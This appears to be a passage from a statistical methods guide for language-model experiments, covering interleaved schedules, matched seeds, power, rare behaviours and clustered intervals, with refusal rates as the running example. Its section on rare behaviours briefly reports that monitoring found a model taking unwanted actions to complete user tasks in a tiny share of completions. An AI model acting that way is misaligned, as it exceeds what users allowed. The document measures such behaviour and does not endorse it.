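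A fixed order can distort a comparison even when nothing changes on the server. In *AMEL* (2026), models judged a series of items within one conversation. When clearly positive items came first and clearly negative ones last, the probability of a "no" rose from 0.07 at position 3 to 1.0 by position 14. The paper acknowledges that this design can't separate the effect of earlier judgments from the effect of the items themselves. *AMEL* found no significant drift when the order was balanced.

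### Building the schedule

This procedure arranges the 2,000 runs of the example into five sessions of five blocks:

```
for each of 5 sessions, on different days and at different hours:
    for each of 5 blocks:
        shuffle the 40 scenarios
        for each scenario:
            toss a fair coin to choose the order A, B or B, A
            add the two runs to the schedule in that order
        insert the sentinel prompts at random positions
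save the schedule
send the requests in the saved order
```

Each block has 80 scored runs, and the two runs of a pair are close together in time. If the team sends requests one at a time, an update can fall between the two runs of at most one pair. If it sends many at once, the order is only approximate, but both prompts still run under nearly the same server conditions. The team should retry failed requests promptly and apply the same retry rule to both prompts.

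*Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (Panossian, 2026) gives a careful example of randomizing model calls. The experiment tested whether two models write more similar programs from a psychological theory when the prompt presents it as labeled instructions instead of connected prose. It had 16 blocks, each with two slots of ten calls, and a random bit for each block decided which slot got the instructions. Panossian fixed the analysis plan before NIST's public random number service produced the output that supplied the 16 bits, so nobody could choose a convenient assignment.

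Panossian treats the 320 calls as repeated measurements within 16 randomized blocks rather than as 320 independent observations. The significance test compares the observed result with the results under all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible assignments. The instructions produced no consistent improvement. A saved schedule from an ordinary random number generator would be enough for most studies, but Panossian's way of counting units is worth copying.

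### When interleaving fails

Interleaving cancels a shift only to the extent that it affects both conditions equally, which it may not if their refusal rates differ a lot. Suppose prompt A produces refusals 30% of the time in every scenario and prompt B 5%. By the p(1 − p)δ formula, a change in token scores that raises A's rate by 2 points raises B's by only about half a point, so the difference between them grows by about 1.5 points.

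The effect of the prompt may also change between sessions, for example because a filter that reacts to a phrase in B is active only on some days. If this adds a standard deviation of 2 points to the difference, the standard error is 3.3 points with one session and 2.7 with five. More runs in the same session don't reduce this part of the error.

Neighboring runs can influence each other too. A run under A may leave a prefix in the cache for the next run under B, or delay that run by using up a rate limit. Random order balances such effects only if they are equally strong from A to B and from B to A. Panossian's analysis assumes that no slot affects another, and Panossian acknowledges that the data can't test this assumption.

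No ordering of the runs can remove a difference that accompanies a condition in every block, such as a prompt length that makes only condition B eligible for caching.

### Matching requests and fixing the software

Lin advises researchers to keep the environment stable. Researchers outside the provider can't guarantee this on a commercial endpoint, but they can make the two conditions' requests identical apart from the system prompt by sending them to the same host and model snapshot, with the same explicit settings and cache treatment.

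Gateways make a comparison harder to protect because they can send runs of the same model to different hosts. Akimitsu configured the gateway to avoid certain hosts for 12 models because those hosts capped answers below the 32,000 tokens requested. Excluding some hosts still lets the gateway choose among the rest, so a team comparing conditions should specify one host and forbid substitutes.

Researchers can also lose access to a host during a study. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) reports the loss of original access to six models, after which new calls went through commercial gateways. It kept comparisons within each setup and did not treat differences between old and new results as changes in the models. A team that has to switch hosts should do the same and rerun both conditions on the new host.

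Matching controls only what a request specifies. Running an open model on the team's own machines with fixed software also rules out provider updates and other customers' traffic. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) gives evidence that this can work well. In 12 experiments, models on a local vLLM server answered the same questions in 30 to 100 passes, with a separate seed for every answer. The number of correct answers varied between passes no more than independent draws would predict.

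Ali's tests could have missed dependence confined to a few questions, and they covered only models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Self-hosting also leaves the team's own batching and caching in place, and closed models can't be self-hosted.

### Matched random seeds

A team that controls the sampler can use the same random numbers in both conditions. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) traces the idea to simulation research, where it is called common random numbers.

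Suppose the first token decides whether the model refuses, and the probability of refusal is 0.30 under condition A and 0.35 under condition B. If both conditions share one random draw between 0 and 1, as in the earlier example of a reused seed, their outcomes differ only when the draw falls between 0.30 and 0.35, which happens 5% of the time. With separate draws, they differ 44% of the time. Sharing the draw reduces the variance of the difference to about a ninth of its value with separate draws, without changing either refusal rate.

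Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested matched seeds on pairs of models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. Matched seeds reduce the variance of the difference between two models' scores by twice the covariance that the shared randomness creates. On multiple-choice computer science questions, the method needed 40% fewer samples to compare Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and up to 75% fewer for the most similar pairs, but it did not reduce the number needed for very different models.

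Matching random numbers helps less when answers are long. Once the two texts differ, the same random number applies to different choices, and later outcomes may be nearly independent. This is consistent with results for pairs of Qwen models, where matching saved at least 10% of samples for about 61% of pairs on math problems that required only a number, but for about 32% on programming problems that required code. Matching would probably help little with a model that reasons for thousands of tokens before deciding whether to refuse.

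In the running example, even matching that removed all the run-to-run noise would lower the standard error only from 2.6 to 2.2 points, because the effect would still vary between scenarios. Matching matters more when each scenario has only one or two runs.

Each combination of scenario and repetition needs its own seed, which the team uses once under condition A and once under condition B. Ali reports an experiment in which all questions in a pass shared one seed. The proportions of answers A, B, C and D varied between passes 11.8 times as much as they would by chance. The number of correct answers showed no excess variation, because a draw that favored answer B helped on some questions and hurt on others. In a refusal experiment, these effects might not cancel.

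Commercial endpoints often make it impossible to match runs by seed. The APIs used in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* accept no sampling seed. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) sent one request 50 times with a fixed seed, and the first three replies each contained a different program. Such a seed might still align the opening tokens, but experimenters would have to check.

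Matched seeds also change what a study measures when a judge picks the better of two answers. Suppose one model gives the preferred answer 40% of the time and another 50%. With separate draws, the weaker model wins 20% of comparisons and the stronger one 30%. If both models use the same draw to choose a single-token answer, they win 0% and 10%. The gap is 10 percentage points in both cases, but Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that when three or more models are ranked by win rate, the ranking can depend on whether they share draws.

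### Provider batch jobs

Many providers offer a discount for batch jobs, in which a customer uploads a file of requests and collects the answers later. The customer doesn't control the order in which the provider processes the requests, so shuffling the file doesn't guarantee that the runs will be interleaved.

Zhou and colleagues used one job for each combination of model and prompt version, and ran different models on different days over two weeks. Their comparison of the two prompts is therefore also a comparison of two jobs, and their leaderboard compares models tested on different days. Neither problem affects the results if the services were stable, but the data can't show whether they were. The paper recommends timestamping requests or interleaving them.

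A team using batch jobs should put both conditions in every job. A single large job is still risky because the provider could group requests that begin with the same text to reuse stored prefixes, which would separate the two system prompts again. It would be better to submit each of the 25 blocks as its own small job and spread the jobs over several days. Any grouping then happens within a job, and the team can calculate the difference between conditions separately for each job.

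### Sentinel prompts

A sentinel is a fixed prompt that the team repeats throughout a study to detect changes in the service. It can show roughly when the service changed, but it doesn't remove any fault. Because every block is balanced, the team can then estimate the effect separately before and after the change.

Sentinels that measure token probabilities are the most sensitive. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) found that log probabilities can reveal a single step of fine-tuning, and that a one-token prompt works almost as well as a longer one. If an endpoint doesn't report log probabilities, the team can use prompts whose most likely next tokens are nearly tied, as in Chauvin and colleagues (2026).

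A sentinel scored only for refusals is much weaker. Five borderline prompts, each run once in each of the 25 blocks, give 125 runs. The difference in refusal rate between the first and second halves of the study would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a change would have to be at least about 25 points for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

A drift probe that detects no change is reassuring but not conclusive. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, some runs were separated by a gap of less than an hour, and the drift probe covered periods about ten times as long as that gap. The paper found no evidence of drift but rightly did not rule it out.

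### Null comparisons

A null comparison, or A/A test, compares a condition with itself. The team could add a third arm, A′, to its schedule, using the same system prompt as A. It would then analyze A against A′ exactly as it analyzes A against B. The true difference is zero, so about 5% of such tests should be significant at the 5% level. A higher rate would mean that something besides the prompt differs between the arms or that the error bars are too small.

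When A is compared with itself, the two arms must follow the same schedule as A and B in the study. If A and B ran on different days, randomly splitting one session's runs of A into two halves would not show how much results vary between days.

A single null comparison that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that a design is sound. Suppose each arm runs in its own session, and shifts between sessions have a standard deviation of 2 points. The prompts are identical, so the true difference D is zero. The standard error calculated from the scenarios is 1.3 points, but the true standard error is 3.1. The comparison would give a false positive 41% of the time, and the other 59% of the time this badly flawed design would appear sound.

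The table shows how many independent null comparisons a team needs for an 80% chance of noticing an inflated false-positive rate. The third column gives the number needed if the team counts significant results. The last column gives the number needed if the team instead divides each difference by its standard error, squares the result and adds up the squares. If the standard errors are right, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with a mean equal to the number of comparisons.

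| True false-positive rate | Chance that one test looks clean | Tests needed, counting significant results | Tests needed, using sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | about 170 | about 100 |
| 20% | 80% | 27 | 17 |
| 41% | 59% | 7 | 4 |

Each null comparison also needs its own sessions, because comparisons that share a session are not independent. Few teams can run enough of them to verify that their error bars are accurate, so null comparisons are mainly useful for catching gross faults. They can't detect a problem that occurs only under B, such as a judge that misclassifies B's apologies as refusals.

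Some published studies contain null comparisons without calling them that. The eight identical runs by Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues form 28 pairs, and 12 of those pairs would differ significantly if the within-run standard error of about 0.9 puzzles were the only error. All 12 involve one of the same two low-scoring runs, so they are far from independent evidence, but they show how easily someone could mistake identical conditions for different ones.

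Zhou and colleagues tested whether pass rates differed between the five identical runs of each problem. Their combined statistic for 14 models was 42.7 under one prompt and 53.8 under the other. Chance alone would average 56, so there was no sign of a difference between runs. However, all five runs were in the same job, so the test could not detect differences between jobs. Ali collected a set of 48,000 temperature-0 answers twice on local servers, and only 6 of the chosen options differed, which is strong evidence of stability for one self-hosted setup.

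*Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) proposes a stricter standard. Its null hypothesis includes rewordings that don't change a prompt's meaning, and the test rejects this hypothesis only if the new prompt's rate is far enough from the rate of every rewording. Suppose five rewordings of prompt A have refusal rates of 26%, 28%, 30%, 31% and 34%, and prompt B has a rate of 33%. With enough runs, B would differ significantly from the original A at 30%, but it is only 1 point from one of A's rewordings. The team could say that B raised refusals relative to A's exact wording, but not that B's meaning caused the increase.

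## Choosing the number of scenarios, runs and sessions

A balanced schedule keeps a comparison fair, but it may still be too imprecise to detect the effect the team is looking for. Power is the probability that a study gets a statistically significant result when a true effect of a given size exists. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a design would detect with a stated power, here 80%.

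### The minimum detectable difference

At the 5% level, a result is significant if the estimated difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true difference, and 80% of them are higher than 0.84 standard errors below it. A true difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors therefore gives a significant result 80% of the time. With the paired variance from the previous section, the minimum detectable difference is

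2.8 × √((D + 2W/R)/N),

where D is the variance of the prompt's effect between scenarios, W is the variance between runs of one scenario, R is the number of runs per prompt and N is the number of scenarios. The table uses the example's values, D = 0.02 and W = 0.084. Every design has 1,000 runs per condition.

| Scenarios | Runs per scenario | Standard error | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
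| 40 | 25 | 2.6 points | 7.2 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.9 points | 5.4 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1.6 points | 4.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 points | 3.8 points |

If prompt B raises refusals by 5 points, the team has a 49% chance of detecting the effect with 40 scenarios and an 86% chance with 200. A non-significant result from the smaller design would be only weak evidence against an effect of that size.

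For a claim about these scenarios only, D drops out of the calculation and the split doesn't matter, so any of the four designs could detect a difference of about 3.6 points.

Miller solves the same formula for the number of questions. In his example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. Correcting the error in his paired variance, mentioned earlier, lowers the 969 to 727. But the example also assumes no run-to-run noise. With one sampled answer per question, it would take about 3,600 questions, so the suggested minimum is too low for most experiments.

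### Why repetition helps a comparison more

For a single refusal rate, even unlimited runs were worth at most 1.67 independent runs per scenario. For a paired comparison, the variance per scenario falls from D + 2W with one run to D with unlimited runs, so the limit is

1 + 2W/D,

which is 9.4 in the example. Pairing removes most of the variation in difficulty between scenarios but none of the noise between runs, so that noise makes up most of what is left, and repetition can reduce it. With 40 scenarios, the minimum detectable difference falls from 19.2 points with one run per scenario to 7.2 with 25, and would reach 6.3 with unlimited runs.

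The limit depends heavily on D. The limit would be only 2.3 with the D of 0.126 given earlier for a less similar pair of conditions. A small D seems realistic for two similar prompts. Zhou and colleagues say that with 99 coding problems and five runs each, they could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 5 points between their two prompt versions. For a model with their median W of about 0.05, that implies a D of roughly 0.01.

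If the first token determines whether the model refuses and the API returns token probabilities, a team can get the probability of refusal from one request, which removes the run-to-run noise. Miller recommends using this probability when it is available. This doesn't work for models that reason before they answer.

### Pricing scenarios against runs

The table of designs favors many scenarios with few runs, but it treats scenarios as free. Let c_p be the cost of writing and checking one scenario, and c_g the cost of one run. For a single rate, N scenarios cost N(c_p + R·c_g), and the variance is (B + W/R)/N, where B is the variance of the refusal rate between scenarios. For a fixed budget, the variance is proportional to the product

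(B + W/R)(c_p + R·c_g).

Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on R: B·c_g·R, which grows with R, and W·c_p/R, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the formula that Zhou and colleagues use:

R = √(W·c_p / (B·c_g)).

In a paired comparison, each scenario needs 2R runs and the variance is (D + 2W/R)/N. The factors of 2 cancel, and the best number of runs per prompt is

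R = √(W·c_p / (D·c_g)).

Suppose a scenario costs $3 and a run costs 2 cents, a ratio of 150. The best R is then 10 for a single rate and 25 for the comparison, so the original design of 40 scenarios with 25 runs under each prompt was a good choice at these prices. It costs $160. For the same money, the team could afford 50 scenarios with five runs under each prompt, but the smallest difference it could detect would be 9.2 points instead of 7.2. This reverses the ranking in the table. If each run were a $2 agent episode, the best R for the comparison would be between 2 and 3.

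The exact value of R matters little. Halving or doubling it from 25 raises the standard error by about 5%. Zhou and colleagues found that the choice mattered even less for single scores on their coding problems. Five runs were optimal when a problem cost about 88 times as much as a run. If problems cost ten times as much, using five runs would make the interval only 1.3% wider than using the optimal number, and if they cost a tenth as much, 9% wider.

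They also say that repetition becomes worthwhile once a problem uses more of the budget than about 3.5 runs, because the formula then gives an R above 1. But R must be a whole number, and a second run lowers the variance for a given budget only if c_p/c_g is greater than 2B/W, which is about 7 for their data. For a paired comparison the threshold is 2D/W, or about 0.5 in the example, so a second run is nearly always worthwhile.

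The formula assumes that each new scenario takes as much effort to write as the last and is just as independent. Neither assumption holds once a team starts running out of ideas. Filling in another template is easy partly because it adds less information.

### Sessions as a third level

The prompt's effect may also vary from session to session. If S is the variance of that variation and M the number of sessions, the variance of the difference becomes

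D/N + S/M + 2W/(NR),

where R counts a scenario's runs under one prompt across all sessions. Only more sessions reduce the middle term. Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of 2 points between sessions. With 200 scenarios and five runs, all in one session, the team could detect 7.2 points, the same as with 40 scenarios and a perfectly stable effect. Spreading the runs over five sessions brings this down to 5.2 points, and 20 sessions bring it to 4.8.

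The team can't calculate the middle term without an estimate of S, and two sessions provide a poor one because they give only one difference, which can be small by chance. If the true standard deviation is 2 points, the effects in two sessions will differ by less than 1 point 28% of the time, even with no run-to-run noise. The table shows what a measured standard deviation of 2 points implies about the true one, assuming a normal distribution and again ignoring run noise.

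| Sessions | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 to 64 points |
| 5 | 1.2 to 5.7 points |
| 10 | 1.4 to 3.7 points |
| 20 | 1.5 to 2.9 points |

Running more sessions takes more calendar time but adds almost nothing to API fees, so it makes more sense to spread the main study over ten or more sessions than to spend weeks measuring S beforehand.

### Planning a pilot

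The small pilot described earlier, with two or three runs per scenario, is enough for a single rate. Zhou and colleagues' pilots estimated the limit on repetition with an average error of 0.18 to 0.27. Using all five runs reduced the error only to 0.16, because the researchers checked each estimate against a different set of problems.

A paired comparison needs a larger pilot because D is what remains after subtracting a large amount of run noise:

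D̂ = (sample variance of the N observed differences) − 2Ŵ/R.

With 40 scenarios and two runs under each prompt, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.027, which is larger than the true D of 0.02. With ten runs it is about 0.008. (Both figures use a normal approximation.) For the example, a reasonable pilot would look like this:

1. Draw 40 scenarios at random from the same source as the main study. If they come from templates, draw whole templates, as Miller advises for related questions.
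2. Run each scenario twice under each prompt in each of five sessions, with the prompts interleaved.
3. Estimate W from runs in the same session, then D by subtraction.
4. Calculate the minimum detectable difference of each affordable design, once with the estimated D and once with a pessimistic value two standard errors higher.

With the pessimistic value of D, 0.036, the minimum detectable difference rises to 9.2 points for 40 scenarios with 25 runs each, and to 5.2 points for 200 scenarios with five runs each. Using more scenarios therefore also protects better against a bad guess about D.

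The team should not base the size of the main study on the effect it sees in the pilot. That estimate has a margin of error of about 6 points, and an overestimate would make the main study too small. If the team uses only the pilot's variances to choose the size, it can include the pilot's 800 runs in the main data with little harm to the error rate. If it changes the scenarios or prompts after looking at the results, it should discard the pilot runs.

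### Rare behaviors

If a behavior never occurs in 100 independent runs, its rate could still be close to 3%. At that rate, the chance of not seeing it in 100 runs is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. In general, if a behavior never occurs in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n.

Many behaviors that interest safety researchers are much rarer than that. While monitoring Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found certain unwanted actions, taken to complete a user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a study with 2,000 runs would have an 18% chance of recording at least one event. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 runs.

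For a claim about new scenarios, the upper limit can be far higher than 3/n. Suppose a behavior always occurs in 2% of scenarios and never in the others. A random set of 40 scenarios then has a 45% chance of including none where the behavior occurs, in which case no number of runs would reveal it. If the team sees no events in 1,000 runs spread across 40 scenarios, then without further assumptions the upper limit has to be calculated from the 40 scenarios, which gives 7.2%, rather than from the 1,000 runs, which would give 0.3%.

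Comparing two low rates is harder still. For independent runs with rates p and q, the number needed per condition for 80% power is

2.8² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

Detecting a doubling in a behavior's rate takes about 750 runs per condition if the lower rate is 3%, 2,300 if it is 1%, and 23,500 if it is 0.1%. In each case the lower-rate condition would produce about 23 events, so the expected number of events is a better guide than the number of runs.

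The number of runs needed depends heavily on the size of the gap between models. If model X misbehaves in 3.1% of runs in a safety test, model Y in 3.3% and model Z in 39%, it takes far more runs to distinguish X from Y than to distinguish either from Z.

By the formula, telling 3.1% from 3.3% takes about 120,000 independent runs per model, while telling 3.1% from 39% takes about 17. An exact test would need a few more than 17, because the formula is rough for such small samples. With 1,000 runs per model, the 0.2-point gap would have a margin of error of 1.5 points. The gap between X and Z is therefore convincing even from a small test, but these figures don't justify ranking X above Y unless the test was very large.

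Pairing helps if both models misbehave in the same scenarios. If Y also misbehaved in half of the scenarios where X did, about 65,000 scenarios with one run each would be enough, which is still far beyond most budgets. Teams studying rare behaviors usually do better by writing scenarios in which the behavior is more common and limiting their claims to such scenarios.

### Fixed rules such as 3, 5 or 30 repeats

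Many studies don't repeat runs. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility*, a 2025 survey, found that a significant fraction of code benchmarks still lacked repeated experiments. Researchers who repeat runs often pick a round number. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) uses about 100 repeats of each prompt on data science tasks and reports patterns of instability that single runs miss. Zhou and colleagues cite *Do repetitions matter?* (2025) as further evidence that scores vary between repeats. Such variation is a good reason to repeat runs, but it doesn't determine how many runs to use.

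The table shows how far the standard error would be above the value that unlimited runs of the same scenarios would give.

| Runs per scenario | Coding score, median model | Refusal rate in the example | Paired difference in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 29% | 207% |
| 3 | 6% | 11% | 95% |
| 5 | 3% | 6% | 64% |
| 30 | 1% | 1% | 13% |
| 100 | under 1% | under 1% | 4% |

Three runs are plenty for the coding score, but they leave the standard error of the paired difference at almost twice its minimum. Thirty runs are wasteful for a single score unless scenarios are very expensive, but they can be sensible for comparing similar prompts. The number 30 probably comes from a rough rule in introductory statistics for how many observations are needed for a sample average to follow a normal distribution. That rule is about independent observations, so it doesn't justify running one scenario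 30 times to support a claim about new scenarios.

Running each prompt 100 times makes sense when the aim is to describe each prompt separately, as in *One Run Is Not Enough*. An estimated refusal rate of 50% still has a margin of error of about 10 points with 100 runs, compared with 18 points with 30. With five runs, a researcher can learn little beyond whether the model nearly always does the same thing.

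Bjarnason and colleagues' figure of nine runs per agent is more useful than a round number because it was calculated from a measured variance and a stated effect, but another benchmark would need its own calculation. Separating W from B requires at least two runs per scenario. If a team needs a default, five runs per scenario is reasonable for single rates, and 10 to 25 for comparing similar prompts on scenarios that take a lot of work to write.

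### When to stop

Suppose the team adds 40 new scenarios in each of five sessions and tests the difference between the prompts after every session, planning to stop as soon as p falls below 0.05. If the prompts have the same effect, each test alone has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive across the five tests is about 14%, which is less than 25% because the tests share data. With ten equally spaced tests it would be 19%, and with no limit on the number of tests, the team would be certain to get a significant result eventually.

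(If every session repeats the same 40 scenarios, the inflation for a claim about new scenarios is smaller, since an unlucky choice of scenarios affects all the looks alike.)

Early stopping also exaggerates real effects. After the first session, with 40 scenarios and five runs under each prompt, the standard error is 3.7 points, so only a difference of at least 7.2 points would be significant. If the true effect is 3 points and the team stops there with a significant result, it will report more than twice the true value.

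Lin advises researchers to fix a rule for precision or stopping in advance and report it. The simplest rule is a fixed number of scenarios, runs and sessions with one test at the end. Stopping once the interval for the difference between A and B is narrow enough is also fairly safe, because that rule depends on the spread of the data rather than on whether B appears to beat A. Stopping on interval width is less safe when estimating the rate of a single rare behavior. If by chance the behavior has not yet occurred, the estimated variance is zero, and the study would stop with an estimate that is too low.

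Group sequential methods let a team look at the results at planned points before an experiment ends by requiring stronger evidence at each look. For five equally spaced looks, Pocock's method uses a threshold of 2.41 standard errors every time instead of 1.96. The O'Brien–Fleming method starts at 4.56 and falls to 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and finally 2.04. Both keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

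To keep 80% power, Pocock's method needs a maximum sample about 23% larger than a fixed design, and O'Brien–Fleming needs one about 3% larger. O'Brien–Fleming is usually the better choice for model experiments, since it adds little to the sample if the study runs to the end and still allows an early stop when the effect is very large. Alpha-spending versions allow the timing of the interim analyses to change, which is useful if a model endpoint goes down.

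A team that wants to check results continuously can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value, however often the team looks. Each interval is wider than an ordinary confidence interval at the same sample size.

These methods correct only for repeated looks, so the standard error at each look still has to account for shared scenarios and sessions. The team should stop only at the end of a complete block, so that both prompts have the same scenarios and the same exposure to the server.

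## Intervals and tests for dependent runs

Whether a team tests its results once or at several planned points, it needs a standard error that accounts for correlation between runs that share a scenario or session. Methods for estimating that standard error usually give similar results with 200 scenarios but can differ sharply with six.

### A worked example

Suppose a team runs six scenarios five times under each of two system prompts. The table gives the number of refusals out of five.

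| Scenario | Prompt A | Prompt B | Difference in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | +100 points |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | +80 points |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | +40 points |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | −20 points |
| All | 10 of 30 | 20 of 30 | +33 points |

The pooled test treats the 30 runs of each prompt as independent. The overall refusal rate is 50%, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.5 × 0.5 × 2/30), or 12.9 points. The observed difference is 2.58 standard errors from zero, which gives p = 0.01.

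The scenario-level test uses only the six numbers in the last column. Their mean is 33.3 points and their standard deviation is 48.4, so the standard error is 48.4/√6, or 19.8 points. The mean is 1.69 standard errors from zero. A t-test with five degrees of freedom gives p = 0.15 and a 95% interval from −18 to 84 points.

The scenario-level test does not yet support the claim that prompt B raises refusals in new scenarios, because most of the increase came from two of the six scenarios tested. With the pooled test, the team would have reported that prompt B raises refusals.

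Averaging the runs of each scenario into one value works however strongly those runs are correlated, because any effect they share is contained in that value. The method assumes that the scenarios are independent and that the average difference is roughly normally distributed. It fails if several scenarios come from one template, or if each prompt ran in its own session and a shift between sessions moved all the differences together.

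### Clustered standard errors

A clustered standard error keeps the individual runs but corrects for their correlation. The inputs are every score and a label for the cluster it belongs to. With n scores s and an overall mean s̄, Miller gives the formula

SE = √(SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)),

where SE₀ is the naive standard error and the sum covers every ordered pair of different scores in the same cluster. If scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

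Miller computed clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the naive one was 0.44, a ratio of 3.05. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which translates each math question into many languages, and 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

For repeated runs, the cluster is the scenario, or the template if several scenarios share one. To compare two prompts, the team applies the formula to the differences between paired runs. If every scenario has the same number of runs, the result equals the scenario-level standard error times √((N − 1)/N), where N is the number of scenarios. In the example, the result is 18.1 points, compared with a scenario-level standard error of 19.8.

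Runs can also share a session. A two-way clustered variance estimate adds the estimate clustered by scenario to the one clustered by session, then subtracts the one clustered by scenario-session combination. It needs a fair number of both scenarios and sessions.

### Resampling whole scenarios

A cluster bootstrap replaces the formula with resampling, as in Zhou and colleagues' leaderboard analysis. The team repeatedly draws six scenarios with replacement, keeps all of each scenario's runs under both prompts, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting differences as the interval. The method also works for quantities without a simple formula, such as the ratio of two refusal rates. Miller considers it unnecessary for plain averages.

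The most important choice in a bootstrap is which units to resample. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulated agent tests in which runs were nested within environment configurations, and configurations within scenarios. Intervals labeled 95% contained the true score only 17% of the time when the bootstrap resampled just the runs, 56% when it also resampled configurations, and 95% when it resampled scenarios too. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), resampling whole groups of trials that shared a prompt widened the intervals for individual models by a median factor of 4.1 and the interval for all models together by a factor of 7.6.

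In the worked example, the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 70 points, much narrower than the t interval of −18 to 84. The bootstrap understates the uncertainty because there are only six scenarios.

### Too few clusters

Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap both estimate the variation between clusters from the clusters in the data. With few clusters, the estimate is too low on average and very unstable. If the six differences came from a normal distribution, an interval extending 1.96 clustered standard errors either side of their mean would contain the true mean about 87% of the time instead of 95%. In the example, this method gives p = 0.065, less than half the 0.15 from the t-test. More runs of the same six scenarios would not fix this, because they don't add clusters.

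*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on real results. Each test used either 100 math problems from varying numbers of templates or 40 software repairs from varying numbers of code repositories. The table shows how often a 95% cluster bootstrap interval contained the true score.

| Clusters | Problems per cluster | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 templates | 2 | 97% |
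| 20 templates | 5 | 93% |
| 10 templates | 10 | 85% |
| 8 repositories | 5 | 91% |
| 4 repositories | 10 | 82% |
| 2 repositories | 20 | 53% |
| 1 repository | 40 | 0% |

The simplest remedy is a t distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom, as in the scenario-level test. The CR2 correction adjusts the clustered standard error for its downward bias. The wild cluster bootstrap randomly flips the signs of all deviations within a cluster together. As Qiu points out, these corrections still rely on the clusters in the sample, and no method can estimate variation between clusters from a single cluster.

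As an alternative, Qiu estimates the correlation within clusters from other data, such as a pilot or earlier models' results, and multiplies the width of the naive interval by the square root of the resulting design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for average scores, even with a single repository. The method depends on the estimated correlation applying to the new model, and Qiu found that the correlation varied considerably between systems.

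### Small samples and the normal approximation

Most error bars are the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent observations is approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the theorem for language model tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

A simulation study drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, it generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 independent yes-or-no outcomes). With 100 outcomes, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation with the same setup gives about 87% for 30 outcomes, 77% for 10 and 50% for 3. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95% coverage.

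For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend one of two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from the data. The Bayesian interval starts from a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely. After S successes and F failures, the rate has a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Both intervals had close to the right coverage at every sample size.

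In their simulations of clustered questions, clustered standard errors also failed with small samples, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage. That comparison favors the Bayesian method somewhat, because its prior was the distribution that generated the data. When the prior didn't match that distribution, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide, but their coverage was generally still as good as or better than that of intervals based on the normal approximation.

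Bowyer and colleagues agree that normal intervals are fine when their assumptions hold, but argue that it is hard to know in advance when a sample is large enough and that the alternatives take almost no extra effort.

Later tests support the criticism of normal intervals but not every recommended alternative. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated samples of 15 to 100 items with success rates from 2% to 98%. For yes-or-no outcomes, normal intervals averaged 83% coverage and Wilson intervals 95%. For paired yes-or-no outcomes, Arawjo prefers the Bonett–Price interval, a normal interval with a small-sample adjustment, to Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method. The Bonett–Price interval's lowest coverage in any simulated case was 92%, compared with 89% for the Bayesian method. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications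 to Large Language Models* also finds that normal and basic bootstrap intervals have too little coverage, and prefers the Agresti–Coull interval, which is similar to Wilson's.

In these studies, each data point is one answer to one question. A Wilson interval calculated from all 1,000 runs in the running example would therefore still be far too narrow for a claim about new scenarios.

Repetition helps in one respect, because a scenario average can take many values instead of just 0 or 1. For paired differences in continuous scores, Arawjo found that the ordinary t interval's coverage averaged 95% even with 15 items but fell to 87% in the worst case. The scenario-level t-test is therefore a reasonable default from about 15 scenarios, unless the behavior is rare. Arawjo leaves validating methods designed for repeated runs to future work.

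### All-zero and all-one cells

In every scenario of the worked example, prompt B produced either no refusals or five out of five. The usual formula, √(p(1 − p)/5), gives a standard error of zero in each scenario, as if the team knew the refusal rates exactly. But a model with a 55% refusal rate would refuse in all five runs about 5% of the time. The Wilson interval is 57% to 100% for five refusals out of five, and 0% to 43% for none.

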